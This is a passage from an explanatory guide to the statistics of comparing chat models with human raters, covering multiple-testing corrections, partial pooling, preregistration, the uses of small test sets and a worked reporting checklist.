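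Evaluators can also make a model's answers less random by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce error, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the total variance. Raters should see answers produced with the settings users will get.

When raters score each model's answers separately, comparing the models prompt by prompt also reduces the error, since a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance by a third. Raters who choose directly between two answers are already comparing the models prompt by prompt.

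### Dividing judgements between strata

Suppose that writing has 80% of the weight in the overall result and coding has 20%. An evaluator with 600 independent judgements could divide them in the same proportion or equally. With NVIDIA's share of ties in both categories, the margins of error would be:

| Division (writing, coding) | Overall | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 and 120 | ±5.8 points | ±6.5 points | ±13.1 points |
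| 300 and 300 | ±6.8 points | ±8.3 points | ±8.3 points |

The equal division makes the overall result slightly less precise but the coding result much more precise. It is better for a developer who wants to know what to fix, while the proportional division is better for a single decision about which model to release.

Strata with few ties need more judgements, because their results vary more. If 80% of easy prompts end in ties and only 10% of hard ones do, a single judgement varies about twice as much on hard prompts. If the two strata have equal weight, giving the hard prompts about twice as many judgements makes the overall result most precise. A pilot can estimate the share of ties in each stratum before the evaluator commits the budget.

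### Ten categories, ten chances of a false result

Suppose that models A and B are equally good at everything, and the evaluator tests for a significant difference in each of ten categories. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If two models perform equally well, testing for a difference in each of 120 strata at the 5% significance level would typically produce about six false positives. A finding such as "model A is better at summarisation" may therefore mean very little if the evaluator looked at ten categories and reported only the one that stood out.

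The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. Each of ten categories must then pass a 0.5% limit, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The correction also widens intervals by 43% and lowers power, so detecting the same difference takes about 70% more judgements. Holm's method gives the same protection and loses slightly less power. It tests the strongest result against 0.5%, the next against 5% divided by nine, and so on until one fails.

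The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false results among those reported as significant. Each category's p-value is the chance that equally good models would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The evaluator sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and so on. The last p-value below its limit counts as significant, as do all those before it. If the smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 3% and 4%, and the rest are larger, three results are significant under this method but only one under Bonferroni or Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable for choosing what to investigate next, and Holm's method for a public claim.

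Partial pooling takes a different approach and moves each category's result towards the overall one. The less data a category has, the further its result moves. The weight on the category's own result is

weight = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

SE is the category's standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true margins across categories. The evaluator estimates τ by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the variance of the measured margins, then taking the square root. If the measured margins have a standard deviation of 18 points and a typical standard error of 15, the estimate of τ is √(18² − 15²), or about 10 points.

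Suppose model A's overall margin is +3 points, but its margin on eight extraction prompts is −25, with a standard error of 15. The weight on the extraction result is 100/(100 + 225) = 0.31, and the pooled estimate is 3 + 0.31 × (−25 − 3), or about −6. Model A is probably a little worse at extraction, but not by 25 points. With ten times as many extraction prompts and the same −25 margin, the pooled estimate would be about −20.

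Pooling gives more accurate estimates on average, but it can hide a real exception in a small category. With only ten categories, τ is also uncertain. The report should therefore give the original result next to the pooled one.

None of these methods helps if readers don't know how many tests the evaluator ran. Advance registration deals with this by having the evaluator file a dated plan before the first vote. The plan lists the main comparison, the number of judgements, the rule for ties, the categories to be tested and the reasons for excluding a rater. A company that wants to keep it private can publish a hash of the plan, as with a secret prompt file. The evaluator can still explore the data afterwards, as long as the report labels those findings as unplanned.

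The plan should also specify when to stop collecting data. If two models are equally good, an evaluator who tests at the 5% significance level after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant difference has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding one. Using a significance level of about 1.6% at each of the five checks brings the overall chance back to 5%.

### What a small set is good for

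Thirty decisive comparisons can detect a 75:25 split about 80% of the time. If a new version loses to the old one by that margin, the developer will probably find out in a morning of testing.

Small sets are also good at finding failures. If a model fails 10% of requests of some kind, 30 such prompts have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. For a failure rate of 1%, the chance is only 26%. A failure that raters can confirm is informative without any statistics. Zhou and colleagues noticed that LIMA was more likely to give unsafe answers when the malicious intent was implicit. Ten malicious prompts are too few to measure how often that happens, but enough to justify writing 100 more.

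A small test that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, if all n answers are safe, the true rate is probably below 3/n. After 30 safe answers out of 30, it could still be 10%, which would be far too high for a product with millions of users.

A small test can also help the evaluator choose the sample size for a larger one, because it shows how often raters call a tie, how closely they agree and which categories have the widest gaps. But the larger test should use new prompts. If the evaluator picks the category with the most surprising result and adds new judgements to the old ones, the combined result will still include the chance error that made the first result surprising.

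### What to report

Mei and colleagues listed 20 things a paper could report about its human evaluation, such as raters' instructions and pay, and how researchers handled disagreements. They expected most papers to need 15 or 16 of these. More than half of the papers they checked reported seven or fewer, and only five reported more than 13, even though any mention counted. *Measuring what Matters* recommends that papers also report the sample size, a justification of its statistical power and an estimate of uncertainty for every main score.

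The list below combines these with the checks that matter for comparing chat models, using an invented evaluation as an example.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Who ran and paid for the evaluation | Model A's developer |
| The models and settings | Exact versions, dates, system prompts and default temperature, with one answer per prompt |
| The prompts | 300 unpublished prompts written by freelancers, with 50 in each of six categories |
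| Difficulty | 20% easy, 40% medium and 40% hard in every category, with the written rule attached |
| Secrecy and overlap | Model A's developer searched its fine-tuning data and found no matches, and nobody could search model B's data |
| The raters | 100 crowd workers, each paid $16 an hour for six judgements |
| The question and scale | "Which answer would you rather have received?", with options for a tie and "cannot judge" |
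| Judgements per prompt | Two, for a total of 600 |
| Agreement | The same verdict on 161 of 300 prompts (54%), kappa 0.30 |
| Counts | 228 wins, 180 ties and 192 losses for model A |
| Main result | Net win margin of +6.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to +13.6 that allows for two judgements per prompt |
| Planned power | 80% chance of detecting a margin of 11 points |
| Category results | All six published, none significant after Holm's correction |
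| Exclusions and changes of plan | One rater replaced after failing two attention checks, with no other changes to the plan filed before the first vote |
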